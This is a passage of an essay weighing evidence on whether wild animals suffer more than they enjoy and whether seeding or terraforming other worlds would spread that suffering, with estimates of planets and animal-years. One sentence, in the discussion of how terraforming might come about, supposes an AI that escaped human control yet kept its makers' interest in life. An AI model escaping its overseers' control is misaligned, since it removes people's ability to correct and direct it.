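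The correction removed a supposed proof but didn't change the offspring calculation. It also drew attention to the hopeful possibility that each failure hurts less when failure is nearly certain. Gloor (2026), in *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, calls this the "Evening Out Argument" and thinks people have given it too much weight. The argument is somewhat plausible for adult mayflies, which live a day or two and gain little from protecting an injured leg. Sea turtles also lose most of their young, but a hatchling that survives may need its flippers for more than 50 years. Natural selection works through the survivors, which benefit from being able to feel injuries from the start. The high death rate therefore probably doesn't reduce the pain of a hatchling caught by a gull.

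Hunger is another exception. Its purpose is to keep an animal looking for food, so it cannot fade just because it is common. Gloor adds that an animal in chronic pain, from internal parasites for example, can often still breed, while one in constant bliss would probably stop doing what keeps it alive. This is a reason to expect lasting misery to be more common than lasting ecstasy, though mild contentment could still be very common. Groff himself has said that such evolutionary arguments deserve relatively little weight, so neither the original theorem nor its correction is a strong reason to change one's view.

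### How bad are the short lives?

Oscar Horta, a philosopher at the University of Santiago de Compostela, argues for a pessimistic answer without relying on Ng's theorem. In *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes*, Horta (2010) argues that most animals belong to species that have many offspring, and that most die soon after they come into existence, from starvation or predation. These animals have little or no time to experience anything good, and they vastly outnumber the survivors. In *The Problem of Evil in Nature*, Horta (2015) attributes this pattern to evolution under scarcity. Animals produce more young than the available food can support, so early death is the normal outcome, and he regards the excess of suffering as unavoidable.

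Scarcity guarantees the deaths, but it does not determine what the animals feel beforehand, and Heather Browning and Walter Veit disagree with him on that point. In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023), they rework Horta's example of the Atlantic cod, which can lay two million eggs. Suppose one egg in ten hatches, each larva has a 10 per cent chance of being sentient, and each sentient larva suffers for ten seconds before it dies. That comes to 200,000 seconds of suffering, or about 2.3 days. The two fish that survive live 16 years each. Even when Browning and Veit score the suffering at 100 out of 100 and the survivors' average pleasure at only 0.1, they report that total pleasure is more than eight times total suffering.

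Their own figures give a ratio closer to five. The larger problem is that small changes to the assumptions reverse the result. Suffering predominates if a dying larva suffers for a minute instead of ten seconds, or if all the larvae that hatch are sentient. The example does show that total enjoyment can exceed total suffering even with two million eggs, so the number of eggs doesn't settle the matter by itself.

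Their other replies concern the quality of animals' lives and deaths. Many predators kill quickly because prey left alive may escape, and an injured animal may feel little pain at first. The explorer David Livingstone described being in a dreamy state while a lion had hold of him. Rats become less sensitive to pain just after encountering a cat, and a drug that blocks the body's own opioids reverses this effect. Browning and Veit point out that pain would hinder an animal's escape, which gives some reason to expect evolution to delay it.

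Tomasik's evidence, by contrast, suggests that wild animals suffer more than they enjoy. A lioness may take five or six minutes to suffocate a zebra. Once death is certain, natural selection cannot make it less painful, because nothing the animal feels can affect its descendants. Fear may also outlast the danger. In one experiment, mice exposed to a cat for five minutes did worse on memory tests up to four weeks later. Browning and Veit warn that laboratory animals cannot flee, so such studies may exaggerate the effect of predators in the wild. They also suspect that much of prey animals' watchfulness involves no distress, because constant stress damages the body and would be a poor strategy.

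Animals' pleasures are the strongest part of Browning and Veit's case, because earlier writers had largely left them out. A hungry animal feels bad until it eats, and then enjoys the taste and the fullness. Young animals play, birds seem to enjoy singing, and exploring may be rewarding in itself. Browning and Veit also suggest that simply being alive may feel mildly good, since an animal that enjoys existing has more reason to stay alive. If so, a young fish gets a little enjoyment from every hour it lives, and a few quiet days might make up for a quick death.

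This helps survivors more than it helps the young that die. An animal that starves feels hunger without the meal that would have compensated for it. But the young of many species do eat for a while. The ecologist Kim Cuddington has noted that plant-eating insects often spend most of their lives as juveniles, and estimated that being caught and killed takes up at most about 1 per cent of that time. It is a mistake to judge such a life only by its last minutes, though it could still be bad if the rest was mostly hunger or disease.

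Browning and Veit also doubt that very young animals can feel much, because a brain capable of feeling takes a lot of resources to grow and is of little use to a larva whose survival depends mostly on luck. Tomasik cites a European Food Safety Authority review that supports their view, which found that most fish and amphibians are poorly developed at hatching. But some embryos can detect vibrations like those of an approaching predator and hatch early to escape, so at least part of their nervous system is working by then, though it is unknown whether they feel fear.

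Others also doubt the pessimistic view. Gregory Mikkelson wrote about the balance of value in nature in 2018. Browning and Veit credit him with the point that a list of harms proves nothing until someone compares their frequency and intensity with those of the pleasures. *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* cites Mikkelson for the idea that a fish or turtle's pleasure in eating might make up for the early deaths of most of its siblings. It also cites a 2024 work by York as support for the view that vertebrates experience more pleasure than suffering. The manuscript calls these arguments weak and says that, at best, they leave the question open.

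Browning and Veit would accept much of that. They call it an open question whether wild animals' lives are worth living, and claim only to be more optimistic than most. Their paper gives more reason to doubt Horta's confidence than to think that wild animals are happy. Horta reasonably believes that facts about how animals live and die allow informed guesses about their welfare, but so far those guesses depend heavily on which facts the guesser has in mind.

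### What anyone has measured

Scientists paid little attention to animals' feelings at the height of behaviourism, the twentieth-century school of psychology that studied only observable behaviour (Veit, 2025, *The Role of Emotional Suffering in the Animal Kingdom*). The science of animal welfare that later developed concentrated on farms, laboratories and zoos. The biologist Michaël Beaulieu sampled articles published between 2013 and 2022 and found that only 6 per cent of studies in animal welfare journals looked at wild animals, while about 1 per cent of studies in conservation journals mentioned welfare.

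Researchers can measure stress hormones in droppings, feathers or fur, score an animal's body condition, record its calls, and analyse its behaviour on video. In 2020, Harvey and colleagues published a ten-stage procedure for assessing the welfare of individual free-roaming horses. But most of these methods detect how emotionally aroused an animal is, and are poor at showing whether it feels good or bad. Stress hormones, for example, can rise during mating as well as during a chase.

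The charity Wild Animal Initiative warns that researchers often assume a marker reflects an animal's welfare without checking. To validate a marker, researchers would expose animals to conditions very likely to feel good or bad and see whether it changes as expected. Browning proposed such a procedure in 2023, but scientists have hardly begun to use it.

Even a valid marker might show only that one animal is better off than another. To judge whether a life is good on balance, researchers need a scale that covers both good and bad experiences, with a zero point where they cancel out. Comparing species requires that the scale mean the same thing for a cod and a pigeon. Researchers also know more about pain than about pleasure. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation associated with effective altruism, acknowledges this imbalance in its work on whether some species feel more intensely than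 others. Estimates based on existing research may therefore miss much of what animals enjoy.

Sampling is also a problem, because the wild animals that scientists can catch, tag and follow are mostly large ones that have already survived their early days. Researchers who carefully studied a hundred adult trout would learn something about *w*, but nothing about the thousands of siblings that died as fry. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have measured the balance of good and bad over whole lives, early deaths included, for any wild species.

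### Insects and other small animals

The amount of suffering, and possibly whether it outweighs enjoyment, depends on which animals can feel. The numbers below are for animals alive at one time. The bird figure comes from a 2021 estimate by Callaghan and colleagues, and the mammal figure from Greenspoon and colleagues in 2023. The others draw on a 2018 survey of the world's living matter by Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo, and on later work on soil animals. The larger figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

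| Group | Approximate number alive |
|---|---|
| Wild birds | 50 billion |
| Wild land mammals | 130 billion |
| Fish | 10¹⁵ (a million billion) |
| Insects, mites, springtails and other land arthropods | 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ |
| Copepods and other marine arthropods | 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ |
| Nematodes (tiny roundworms) | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ |

There are at least a thousand land arthropods for every fish. Even if each counted for only a thousandth as much as a fish, because it might not be sentient or might feel only faintly, land arthropods would matter at least as much as all fish. Even a small chance that they can feel therefore makes them dominate the total under Tomasik's way of counting. Some people reject this reasoning because it lets a very uncertain possibility outweigh everything that is known.

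Behaviour can make an animal seem more or less conscious than it is. Ng described how a frog may starve while surrounded by motionless insects, because its brain responds only to small things that move. A goose that has begun rolling an egg back to its nest will finish the movement even if someone takes the egg away. Both animals look like automatons, but Ng noticed that when he was learning to drive, he kept reaching for the choke after seeing that it was already pushed in, and he was certainly conscious. He used flexibility as his test, reasoning that feelings are of no use to a species whose responses are all fixed, but might be useful to one that can weigh options.

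Later research has found that kind of flexibility in some invertebrates. In 2021, a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch reviewed the evidence on octopuses, crabs and their relatives for the British government, and Parliament then included them in a law on animal sentience. A 2022 review by Matilda Gibbons and colleagues applied eight similar criteria to insects, such as whether an animal protects an injury or trades off harm against reward. Adult flies, mosquitoes, cockroaches and termites met six. In another experiment, bumblebees avoided painfully hot feeders when cooler ones were just as sweet, but put up with the heat for enough extra sugar. A reflex would not produce that pattern, but a simple program without feelings might, so the result makes sentience more likely without proving it.

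Some evidence suggests that insects don't feel pain. Some praying mantises keep eating or mating despite terrible injuries, although Gloor points out that they might be suppressing pain they can feel at other times. The most abundant groups are also the least studied. Hardly anyone has tested mites, springtails or copepods for signs of pain, and the best-known nematode has only 302 neurons, a tiny fraction of a fruit fly's.

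The offspring calculation depends on the insect's age as well as its species. Gibbons and colleagues suggested that young insects develop the relevant parts of the brain when they have decisions to make. A caterpillar must find food and avoid enemies, while a honeybee larva is fed by workers in a wax cell. So the caterpillar is more likely to feel something when it dies.

Including insects does not necessarily make the answer worse. A table of brood sizes reprinted by Ng lists 75 to 200 eggs for a housefly, far fewer than for a cod. Suppose a fly lays 100 eggs, and two of the offspring survive and each live 30 days with one unit of enjoyment a day. If pain is a hundred times as intense as that enjoyment, the brood's suffering equals its enjoyment when each early death involves about nine minutes of suffering. If the deaths were shorter, or the larvae felt content while feeding, the total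 would be positive. In that case insects might account for most of the happiness in nature, and counting them would be the best argument that wild animals enjoy more than they suffer.

If only vertebrates count, the number of animals falls at least a thousandfold. Almost all of those left are fish, which outnumber wild birds and land mammals together by more than 5,000 to one. Many fish have enormous broods, so Horta's argument still holds, but on a smaller scale. If only birds and mammals can feel, the argument is much weaker. If a pair of birds hatches 20 chicks in its lifetime and two survive, each survivor's life needs to be only nine times as good as an early death is bad for enjoyment to equal suffering. The hardships of adult life could still make suffering greater than enjoyment, but the number of deaths alone would not.

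### What data could settle

Horta disagrees with Browning and Veit mainly about facts. All three add up good and bad experiences, but they differ over how long animals take to die, how much young animals can feel and what animals experience during the rest of their lives. Better measurements could lead them to agree. Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data.

In the fish example, if dying takes ten minutes, the brood's total is +770 when suffering and enjoyment count equally. The total falls to about +70 if suffering counts double, and to roughly −620 if it counts triple. People who use these different weights could still agree completely about what the fish feel. Someone who thinks nothing outweighs the worst agony could agree with Browning and Veit about biology and still conclude that a single animal burning alive in a wildfire outweighs all the enjoyment in the wild.

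Adding up experiences is controversial. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw argues that an animal's later pleasures cannot compensate for its moments of intense suffering, because its mental life isn't connected enough over time. Tatjana Višak replies that pleasure can compensate animals just as it does people. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad objects to trading one individual's pleasure against another's pain. If he is right, the long lives of two cod cannot compensate the larvae that died, and the total that Browning and Veit calculate is irrelevant. We would have to look at how each animal's own life went, and the very large number of bad lives would be hard to dismiss.

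The factor of a hundred in these examples also depends on both fact and judgement. Experiments can measure part of it by testing how much food an animal will give up to avoid a particular pain. Browning and Veit want more evidence of this kind because it shows how animals themselves weigh their experiences. But experiments can't show how a fish that has been swallowed would weigh that experience against its earlier meals, and most of the dispute is about animals in that position.

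## Would a new living world repeat that suffering, and on what scale?

If settlers took cod to a new ocean, the cod would still lay millions of eggs, and nearly all the young would still die. So if terraformers bring animals from Earth, the dispute about animal welfare on Earth also applies to the new planet. Directed panspermia is harder to judge because any animals on a seeded planet would have evolved there from microbes, perhaps over billions of years, and might have little in common with anything alive today. To expect them to suffer, we need either a general reason why evolution produces suffering or a lot of confidence that life on Earth is representative.

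### Scarcity and conflict

In *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World‐Creation*, Gary David O'Brien argues that structural features of natural selection explain why suffering is so common on Earth and make it predictable on a seeded planet too. According to *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, he means scarcity and antagonism, which is conflict between living things.

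Scarcity arises because populations can outgrow any food supply. If every pair of animals left four surviving young, the population would double each generation, and after 100 generations the first pair would have more than 10³⁰ living descendants. No planet could feed them, so on any world, as on Earth, a pair leaves about two survivors on average in the long run. Conflict arises because a living body is a concentrated store of energy and materials, so eating one is often advantageous. In 2016, Sara Weinstein and Armand Kuris counted at least 223 separate origins of parasitism among Earth's animals. These origins aren't fully independent evidence, since all the lineages share one planet and one distant ancestor, but with so many, parasitism is unlikely to be a fluke.

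Scarcity and conflict should arise among almost any life that evolves, but the step from them to suffering is weaker. Bacteria compete for food and viruses kill them in vast numbers, presumably without any suffering. Scarcity also limits how many young survive, but it doesn't determine how many hatch. Albatrosses and cod both replace themselves, but albatrosses lose far fewer young. A planet where most animals bred like albatrosses would still have scarcity, but much less early death. Such a planet seems unlikely, because so many separate lineages on Earth have evolved huge broods, but nothing in natural selection rules it out.

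### A sample of one

Sivula (2022) wondered in *The Cosmic Significance of Directed Panspermia* whether consciousness, or the way suffering works on Earth, might be an "unfortunate anomaly". He added that its occurrence here suggests it could happen elsewhere. I consider the two possible anomalies separately because Earth is much better evidence about one than the other.

We could only have found ourselves on a planet where conscious beings had evolved, however rare such planets are, so Earth gives almost no evidence about how often microbes lead to animals that feel. It does give some evidence about how many worlds with sentient animals contain a great deal of suffering, because we could have evolved among contented animals instead, but it is only one observation. Suppose someone thought the share of these worlds with a great deal of suffering was equally likely to be anything from none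 to all. Observing Earth would raise their estimate of the chance that the next one contains that much suffering from a half to two-thirds, and any further confidence would have to come from theory.

Earth's history offers some clues about which steps toward sentience are hard. The last common ancestor of vertebrates, octopuses and insects lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably a simple worm. If all three groups can feel and the worm could not, feeling evolved more than once, which suggests that it evolves fairly readily in animals with complicated behaviour. The earlier steps look harder, since complex cells seem to have evolved only once. Sandberg writes in *Sowing Seeds in the Cosmos* that microbes on a seeded planet would probably evolve into sentient beings over billions of years. That seems too confident if the microbes are plain bacteria, which would first have to evolve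 into complex cells.

### Pain as a way of steering animals

The manuscript also argues that natural selection should favour pain over other ways of protecting animals from injury, because pain is simple enough to evolve and works unusually well. An animal that hurts when it is injured learns to avoid injury, and so leaves more young. The manuscript cites evidence that punishment generally guides behaviour better than reward does. It adds that missing a reward may cause unpleasant frustration, while avoiding a punishment brings little enjoyment. On this view, suffering would be common even on a world whose animals looked nothing like ours.

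Some kind of pain would probably evolve wherever animals learn from experience, but there is less reason to expect it to be severe. In a 2015 study cited in the manuscript, Jan Kubanek and colleagues gave people small sums of money for some choices and took money away for others. Larger rewards made people more likely to repeat a choice, but large and small penalties deterred them about equally. If animals learned the same way, mild pain would guide their behavior as effectively as agony, though losing a little money is a poor model for physical pain such as a bite.

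The asymmetry is doubtful too. Fruit flies learn to approach a smell they encountered just as a series of electric shocks ended, so the end of a punishment can act as a reward, at least for learning. Even if the manuscript is right about pain, that would only imply that sentient animals elsewhere suffer. Whether they suffer more than they enjoy depends on the same unknowns as on Earth, and Groff and Ng's correction applies to any planet where feelings evolved.

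Pain may be nearly indispensable to a creature that moves about and makes decisions, but a biosphere can exist without such creatures. Microbes lived on Earth for some three billion years before there were any animals. Even now, animals contain only about 0.4 per cent of the carbon in living things, and plants, microbes and fungi contain nearly all the rest.

### Ecosystems by design

Anyone planning a biosphere could therefore leave sentient animals out. Wind can carry pollen, and fungi and bacteria can break down dead plants. In Nautilus' *How Intelligent Could Life Be Without Natural Selection?*, the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum makes the related point that complex life need not always come from natural selection, because intelligent beings can also design it.

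A more ambitious plan would include animals but change what they feel. Once these animals bred on their own, however, natural selection would act on them again. People born without the ability to feel pain often injure themselves badly, and a wild animal in that condition would presumably do worse. A mutation that restored pain and gave its carriers 1 per cent more surviving young could spread from one animal in a million to half the population in about 1,400 generations, which for a small fish might take less than 2,000 years. Someone would have to keep correcting the population for as long as it existed. A world of plants and microbes would be much more stable in this respect, since animals would have to evolve from scratch.

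kbog (2019), in *A vision for anthropocentrism to supplant wild animal suffering*, expects people to manage nature that closely for their own reasons. Growing economies would replace wild ecosystems with specialised organisms, such as algae that absorb carbon dioxide, animals trained to clear up rubbish and fish bred to soak up toxins. People who had made these creatures and depended on them would feel more responsible for their lives. kbog admits that animal farming is a bad precedent. Farmers breed, feed and house their animals, and many of those animals live badly anyway.

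The manuscript accepts that a biosphere could support human life with far fewer painful deaths than Earth's, but objects to assuming that people will build one, since nobody has produced evidence that they are likely to try, let alone succeed. This caution seems the right default for ecosystems copied from Earth. It applies less clearly to Mars, where the scientists who want to introduce life already plan to stop at plants.

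### What has to go right for seeded microbes

Saulius Šimčikas, a researcher who wrote *Wild animal welfare in the far future* in 2022, set out what would have to happen for microbes launched in the near future to produce wild animals that would not otherwise have existed:

1. The microbes reach a suitable planet or moon.
2. It has no life already, and would not have gained any later, either naturally or from someone else's probes.
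3. The microbes survive and establish themselves.
4. Their descendants evolve into sentient animals.
5. In the millions or billions of years this takes, no civilisation or AI from Earth settles the planet, takes it apart or puts it to some other use.
6. Nothing else destroys the new life, whether a natural disaster, aliens or humans who object to spreading wildlife.

Microbes may survive the journey. In *To seed or not to seed*, Soryl and Sandberg (2025) think that humans could soon attempt directed panspermia and might succeed. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, reports that they consider a one-kilogram container of freeze-dried spores enough. One hardy bacterium, when dried and frozen, can withstand 140,000 grays of radiation, which they equate with hundreds of millions of years of background radiation on Earth. Radiation in space is much stronger. At the rate a NASA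 spacecraft measured on its way to Mars, about half a milligray a day, the bacterium would absorb that dose in roughly 800,000 years, which is still ten times as long as a probe at Voyager's speed would need to reach the nearest star.

Soryl and Sandberg also suggest that genetic modification could speed up evolution on the target planet by a factor of about 1,000. Taken literally, this would cut three billion years of evolution to three million. But faster mutation would not add oxygen to the air any sooner, and most of the extra mutations would be harmful, so it is doubtful that animals would evolve that quickly.

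However long astronomers look, they cannot prove that a planet has no life, a problem that Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia* discusses in connection with McKay, Davies and Worden's proposal to use comets. Claudius Gros has suggested aiming at a particular kind of planet around red dwarfs, which are small, dim stars. These planets may have had oxygen in their air from the start, which could have prevented life from ever beginning there, although life from elsewhere might thrive. But oxygen that is already in place would also remove one of the longest delays in the evolution of animals, so the planets where seeding is least likely to harm alien microbes might also be where sentient animals would appear soonest.

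Šimčikas also points out that if humans can seed planets without much difficulty, other civilizations probably can too, and the easiest targets may already have life or be about to receive it. Any one mission therefore makes less difference the easier seeding is.

The fifth condition may be the hardest to meet. Šimčikas thinks large-scale settlement of space is more likely than not, and settlers would reach most seeded planets long before anything there could feel. The microbes are most likely to be left alone if humanity dies out or stays at home. Sivula treats the risk of human extinction as a reason to seed planets soon, because later there might be nobody left to do it. Seeding would then have its largest effect in a future where nobody could help the animals. Šimčikas still considers the chance that all the conditions hold "significant", but doesn't put a number on it.

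### How many animals?

Šimčikas does not consider any of the ways of spreading wildlife very likely, but he ranks them above anything that might happen to wild animals on Earth in the far future, because Earth is only one planet. His list includes terraforming, artificial habitats, seeding and simulation. It also includes creating new universes in a laboratory, which some physicists think may be possible.

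He describes three ways large-scale terraforming could come about. A single AI might be aligned with people who want to settle space only with humans and nature. Humanity might never build superintelligence, perhaps because a world government forbids it, and might spread slowly from planet to planet. Or an AI that escaped human control might still have acquired an interest in living things from the people who made it.

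He assumes the galaxy has roughly 300 million habitable planets. *The Occurrence of Rocky Habitable Zone Planets Around Solar-Like Stars* (Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2020), which used data from the Kepler space telescope, is the source of that figure. NASA presented it as a minimum, based on 7 per cent of Sun-like stars having a rocky planet that could hold liquid water. At the average expected rate of 50 per cent, there would be about two billion.

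Later work has not settled the rate. *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult* (2025) notes that estimates by different groups vary by more than a factor of ten. Planets like Earth lie at the limit of what Kepler could detect, so astronomers have to extrapolate from planets that are larger or closer to their stars. *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity* (2026), which allows for stars with unseen companions, gives rates of roughly 11 to 25 per cent under several of its assumptions. In all this work, "habitable" means only that a planet has about the right size and distance from its star, so a planet counted as habitable might have no air.

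The following estimate shows how the number of planets combines with everything else. It covers terraforming by settlers, counts only vertebrates, and is for illustration. The expected number of animal-years (one animal living for one year) is

*N* × *s* × *A* × *T* × *P*

where the letters stand for the inputs in the table.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| *N*, habitable planets in the galaxy | 300 million | NASA's minimum |
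| *s*, share that receive wild ecosystems | 1 per cent | Invented |
| *A*, vertebrates alive on each at one time | 10¹⁵ | Roughly the number of fish on Earth |
| *T*, how long each ecosystem lasts | 1 billion years | Low estimate of the time Earth has left |
| *P*, chance that all this happens | 0.045 per cent | Product of four invented chances |

*P* is the product of four assumed chances, each conditional on the ones before it. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that humans or their machines settle the galaxy, and a 5 per cent chance that they then want planets for flesh-and-blood people instead of leaving settlement mainly to machines. Suppose also that there is a 30 per cent chance that those planets have wild animals living much as they do on Earth, and a 10 per cent chance that nobody later changes the animals or dismantles the planets. *P* is then 0.045 per cent.

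The expected total is about 1.4 × 10²⁷ animal-years. If Earth keeps its present number of fish for another billion years, they will live 10²⁴ animal-years, so the expected total is about 1,350 times the animal-years that Earth's own wild vertebrates would live in that time. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Expected total, as a multiple of Earth's future |
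|---|---|
| Starting case | 1,350 |
| 2.1 billion habitable planets | 9,450 |
| Half of habitable planets receive wild ecosystems | 67,500 |
| Only 300 planets receive them | 0.14 |
| Ecosystems last 6 billion years | 8,100 |
| Ecosystems last 10,000 years | 0.01 |
| Each planet has 1 per cent as many fish as Earth | 14 |
| Chance of preferring flesh-and-blood settlement is 0.1 per cent | 27 |
| The same chance is 50 per cent | 13,500 |

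The number of habitable planets is the only input anyone has tried to measure, but it affects the answer comparatively little. The share of planets that receive ecosystems and the time those ecosystems last can each change the answer by a factor of 100,000 or more. Both depend mainly on what future people or machines want. They also depend on each other, and simply multiplying them ignores this. A civilisation able to remake three million planets could probably also find other uses for them, so wild ecosystems may last the shortest time in futures where the most planets are remade.

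The average of 1,350 Earths is also misleading because, under the starting assumptions, it combines a 99.955 per cent chance that none of this happens with a 0.045 per cent chance of three million Earths. Anyone who distrusts decisions that rest on small chances of enormous outcomes has good reason to distrust a decision based on this average, especially since the small chance is itself a guess.

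Counting insects and other land arthropods would make the number of animals at least 1,000 times larger, but it would hardly affect the comparison with Earth, because Earth's total would grow by the same factor. Even without insects, the absolute numbers are easy to underestimate. Kahane writes in *Was Evolution Worth It?* that evolution on Earth has involved the suffering of "quadrillions" of sentient beings, but about a quadrillion fish are alive right now. If fish have been as numerous for 400 million years and live for a year on average, about 4 × 10²³ have existed, which is about 400 million times a quadrillion.

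The estimate for seeding planets with microbes is far smaller than the one for terraforming and rests on similar guesswork. It assumes a 20 per cent chance that someone sends microbes to 1,000 planets. Each capsule would have a 10 per cent chance of arriving safely, and each target a 50 per cent chance of being lifeless and staying so. The microbes would have a 10 per cent chance of taking hold and, if they did, a 10 per cent chance of leading to sentient animals. There would also be a 30 per cent chance that nobody and nothing interferes. Multiplying these figures gives an expected 0.03 new worlds with animals. However, one person with a rocket could do the seeding, and the number would rise in proportion if a powerful civilisation seeded millions of planets.

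The scale could also extend beyond our galaxy. Soryl and Sandberg calculate that the expansion of the universe puts about three galaxies a year permanently out of reach, and with them about a billion potentially habitable planets. That is about 330 million per galaxy, close to NASA's minimum. They present this loss as a drawback of delay for people who want to spread life, but it is a benefit for anyone who expects the new biospheres to be bad.

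There are also reasons to think the terraforming estimate is far too high. kbog gives a 60 per cent chance that people will settle a habitable planet around another star before they have broadly terraformed anything in the solar system, because finding a suitable world looks cheaper than making one. By the time terraforming became practical, it would look wasteful, because nearly all of a planet's rock serves only to provide gravity and block radiation for the thin layer of life on top. A spinning habitat with a few metres of shielding could do both with far less material. In a reply to kbog, Tomasik agreed that terraforming and panspermia, if they happen at all, would be brief and followed by a much longer artificial future. The row for ecosystems that last 10,000 years is closer to what he expects than the starting case.

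kbog's point about wasted rock works in both directions, however. Spread out at ten tonnes per square metre, the mass of the Earth would make habitats with about a million times the Earth's surface area. If people gave a thousandth of that to nature reserves, a single dismantled planet would provide as much wild land as 1,000 Earths. Efficient design therefore doesn't guarantee few wild animals, because a civilisation that efficient could easily afford them.

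Šimčikas looked briefly at designs for large space habitats and found plenty about farming but little about wildlife, so he considers it unclear whether they would have wild animals. He adds that very realistic virtual landscapes might satisfy part of the wish for nature. A rich civilisation might still want real nature, and then habitats could matter more than planets. Any estimate for habitats would depend almost entirely on how much wildness the inhabitants wanted and would tolerate indoors, which is unknown.

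### Why digital minds might outnumber animals

Šimčikas doesn't think wild animals should be a priority for people who want to improve the far future, mainly because he expects digital minds to matter much more. Digital minds could live where biological creatures cannot, run more efficiently and use far more resources. Tomasik shares this expectation, and thinks a civilisation advanced enough to scatter living cells across the galaxy would probably also send self-replicating machines.

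Digital animals could far outnumber living ones because much more energy could be available to them. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and animals get only a minute share of that through their food. Machines around a star could collect most of its output. Even if each digital fish needed a kilowatt, which is a very large amount for so small a brain, 1 per cent of the output of a star like the Sun could run about 4 million times as many digital fish as there are living fish on Earth.

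This expectation would most obviously fail if software cannot feel anything. Šimčikas says that spreading biological life would be among the most important concerns for the far future only for someone very confident that digital minds can't or won't be sentient. With a ratio of 4 million, that confidence would have to be extreme, because if both futures were equally likely, a one-in-four-million chance that the digital fish could feel would make the expected numbers equal. People who refuse to let a tiny chance of insect sentience dominate their view of nature will reject this calculation for the same reason.

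The people in charge might also prefer biological life. Tomasik says digital minds will dominate unless there are unforeseen technical difficulties or settlers are extremely nostalgic for living things. Šimčikas takes nostalgia more seriously. He suspects that most people today would rather fill space with humans and nature than with machines, and suggests surveys to find out. If one group controlled a powerful AI and held that preference firmly, machines' greater efficiency might not matter, because the group would have no rivals to outcompete it.

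A long halt in AI development would have a similar effect because it would leave settlement to biological people. Šimčikas wrote in 2022 that superintelligence might be harder to build than many people in his movement expected. Given the progress since then, a deliberate ban looks more likely than technical difficulty to produce this outcome.

Even if digital minds far outnumber wild animals, they may not suffer more in total. One reader of Šimčikas's article proposed coding a hard limit on their pain. But if there were millions of digital minds for every animal, that limit would have to be close to zero for wild animals to account for most of the suffering. Tomasik thinks farmed animals are a better analogy than wild ones for most suffering in the far future, because other beings would create digital minds mainly to use them. Some large simulations might still resemble nature, with creatures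 that nobody looks after. He says a main reason he writes about terraforming and panspermia is that they sound less strange than digital minds and people already discuss them.

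## Is it wrong to create a world of wild animals?

People who agree on how many animals a seeded galaxy would hold and how those animals would feel could still disagree about whether anyone should create them. Philosophers mostly debate this question by discussing directed panspermia, because people who send life to other planets, unlike settlers who terraform one, cannot justify it by their own needs.

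### The case for spreading life

One argument for creating living worlds starts from biology. Mautner (1997), in *Directed Panspermia. 3. Strategies and Motivation for Seeding Star-Forming Clouds*, sets out twelve principles of panbiotic ethics, the version of biotic ethics that aims to expand life. The main steps are:

1. Life is a process in which organised patterns of molecules copy themselves.
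2. Action that leads to a selected outcome is equivalent to the pursuit of a purpose, so life has a purpose, which is to propagate itself.
3. Humans run on the same DNA and proteins as every other cellular organism, so they share that purpose.
4. Good is whatever promotes life, and evil is whatever destroys it.
5. Life is safest when it occupies many worlds, so people should spread it.

Mautner defends the second step by comparing it to Turing's test of intelligence. He treats two things as identical if they are alike in every observable way, so a process that behaves exactly as if it wanted to spread has, in practice, a purpose. By the same reasoning, a forest fire has a purpose, yet nobody concludes that we should help it spread. But Mautner grants that people must define their own purpose, which leaves them free to value life directly.

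He measures success in kilogram-years. In *Life in the Cosmological Future* (2005), he calculated that a 50-kilogram person who lives for a century counts for 5,000. Pain isn't part of this measure, and his mission plan relies on some of the conditions that cause it. He wants to send simple multicellular organisms along with the bacteria, because multicellular life might never evolve elsewhere. He also expects predatory micro-organisms to grow from the capsules, and counts on the struggle between predators and prey to drive higher evolution. Microbes that eat each other presumably feel nothing, but the same struggle would continue among any descendants that could feel pain.

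Mautner hopes that some of those descendants will be intelligent and will spread life further. A flourishing civilisation could make up for a great deal of earlier suffering, but it would have to be enormous. Earth has had more than three trillion fish for every human being who ever lived. If a seeded planet had a similar history and its animals mostly lived badly, a civilisation the size of ours would make little difference to the total. It would have to spread to other stars, and then it might seed more planets and repeat the process. Anyone who mainly wants intelligent beings to flourish among the stars could pursue that more directly by helping humanity survive and flourish there, since seeding mostly adds insurance in case humanity fails.

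Claudius Gros thinks value lies in complex life. In *Why planetary and exoplanetary protection differ* (2019), he points out that nobody feels guilty about killing a few billion bacteria by brushing their teeth. He would cancel a landing if the probe detected life from orbit, but considers it right to give a sterile planet the chance to evolve higher organisms. One objection to his original plan is that some of the target planets will not stay habitable, so everything on them will die. *Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* answers that the value of being alive does not depend on avoiding death, which is inescapable anyway. That seems right about death, but it doesn't address hunger or parasites, which can make a life bad however long it lasts.

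In *Greening the Universe* (2022), the environmental philosopher Andrea Owe defends ecocentrism, the view that ecosystems and the living Earth as a whole have value in their own right. Owe places the highest value on the "ecosphere" and its continuing story, but also values the wellbeing of individual organisms. Owe gives three reasons to expand into space. First, catastrophes threaten all life on Earth, and the Sun will eventually make the planet uninhabitable. Second, whatever has value has the same value at any place and time, so a larger future offers more of it. Third, it is better for life to flourish than merely to continue.

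The last reason leads Owe to prefer terraformed planets or artificial habitats with whole ecosystems over microbial seeding, which would make life start again from almost nothing. Owe mentions suffering only briefly, in a list of practical challenges, but Owe's other commitments make it a much bigger problem. Owe suspects that some form of sentience runs through much of nature, and wants new worlds to meet the needs of all their inhabitants to a roughly equal extent. A pond in which 998 of every 1,000 young fish die early does not meet that standard. Owe also thinks the time for leaving nature alone is over and that people should actively help other living things. An ecocentrist who took these commitments seriously would create closely managed worlds, if any.

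Ecocentrists could also pursue much of what they value without leaving Earth. Jebari and Sandberg argue in *Ecocentrism and Biosphere Life Extension* (2022) that a technological civilisation could keep Earth's biosphere alive for perhaps several billion extra years. They conclude that even people who care only about ecosystems have strong reason to want humanity to survive.

### Sivula's favourable case

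Oskari Sivula gives the most careful argument for seeding, although he ends up advising against it for now. What Sivula calls the "favourable case" has four premises:

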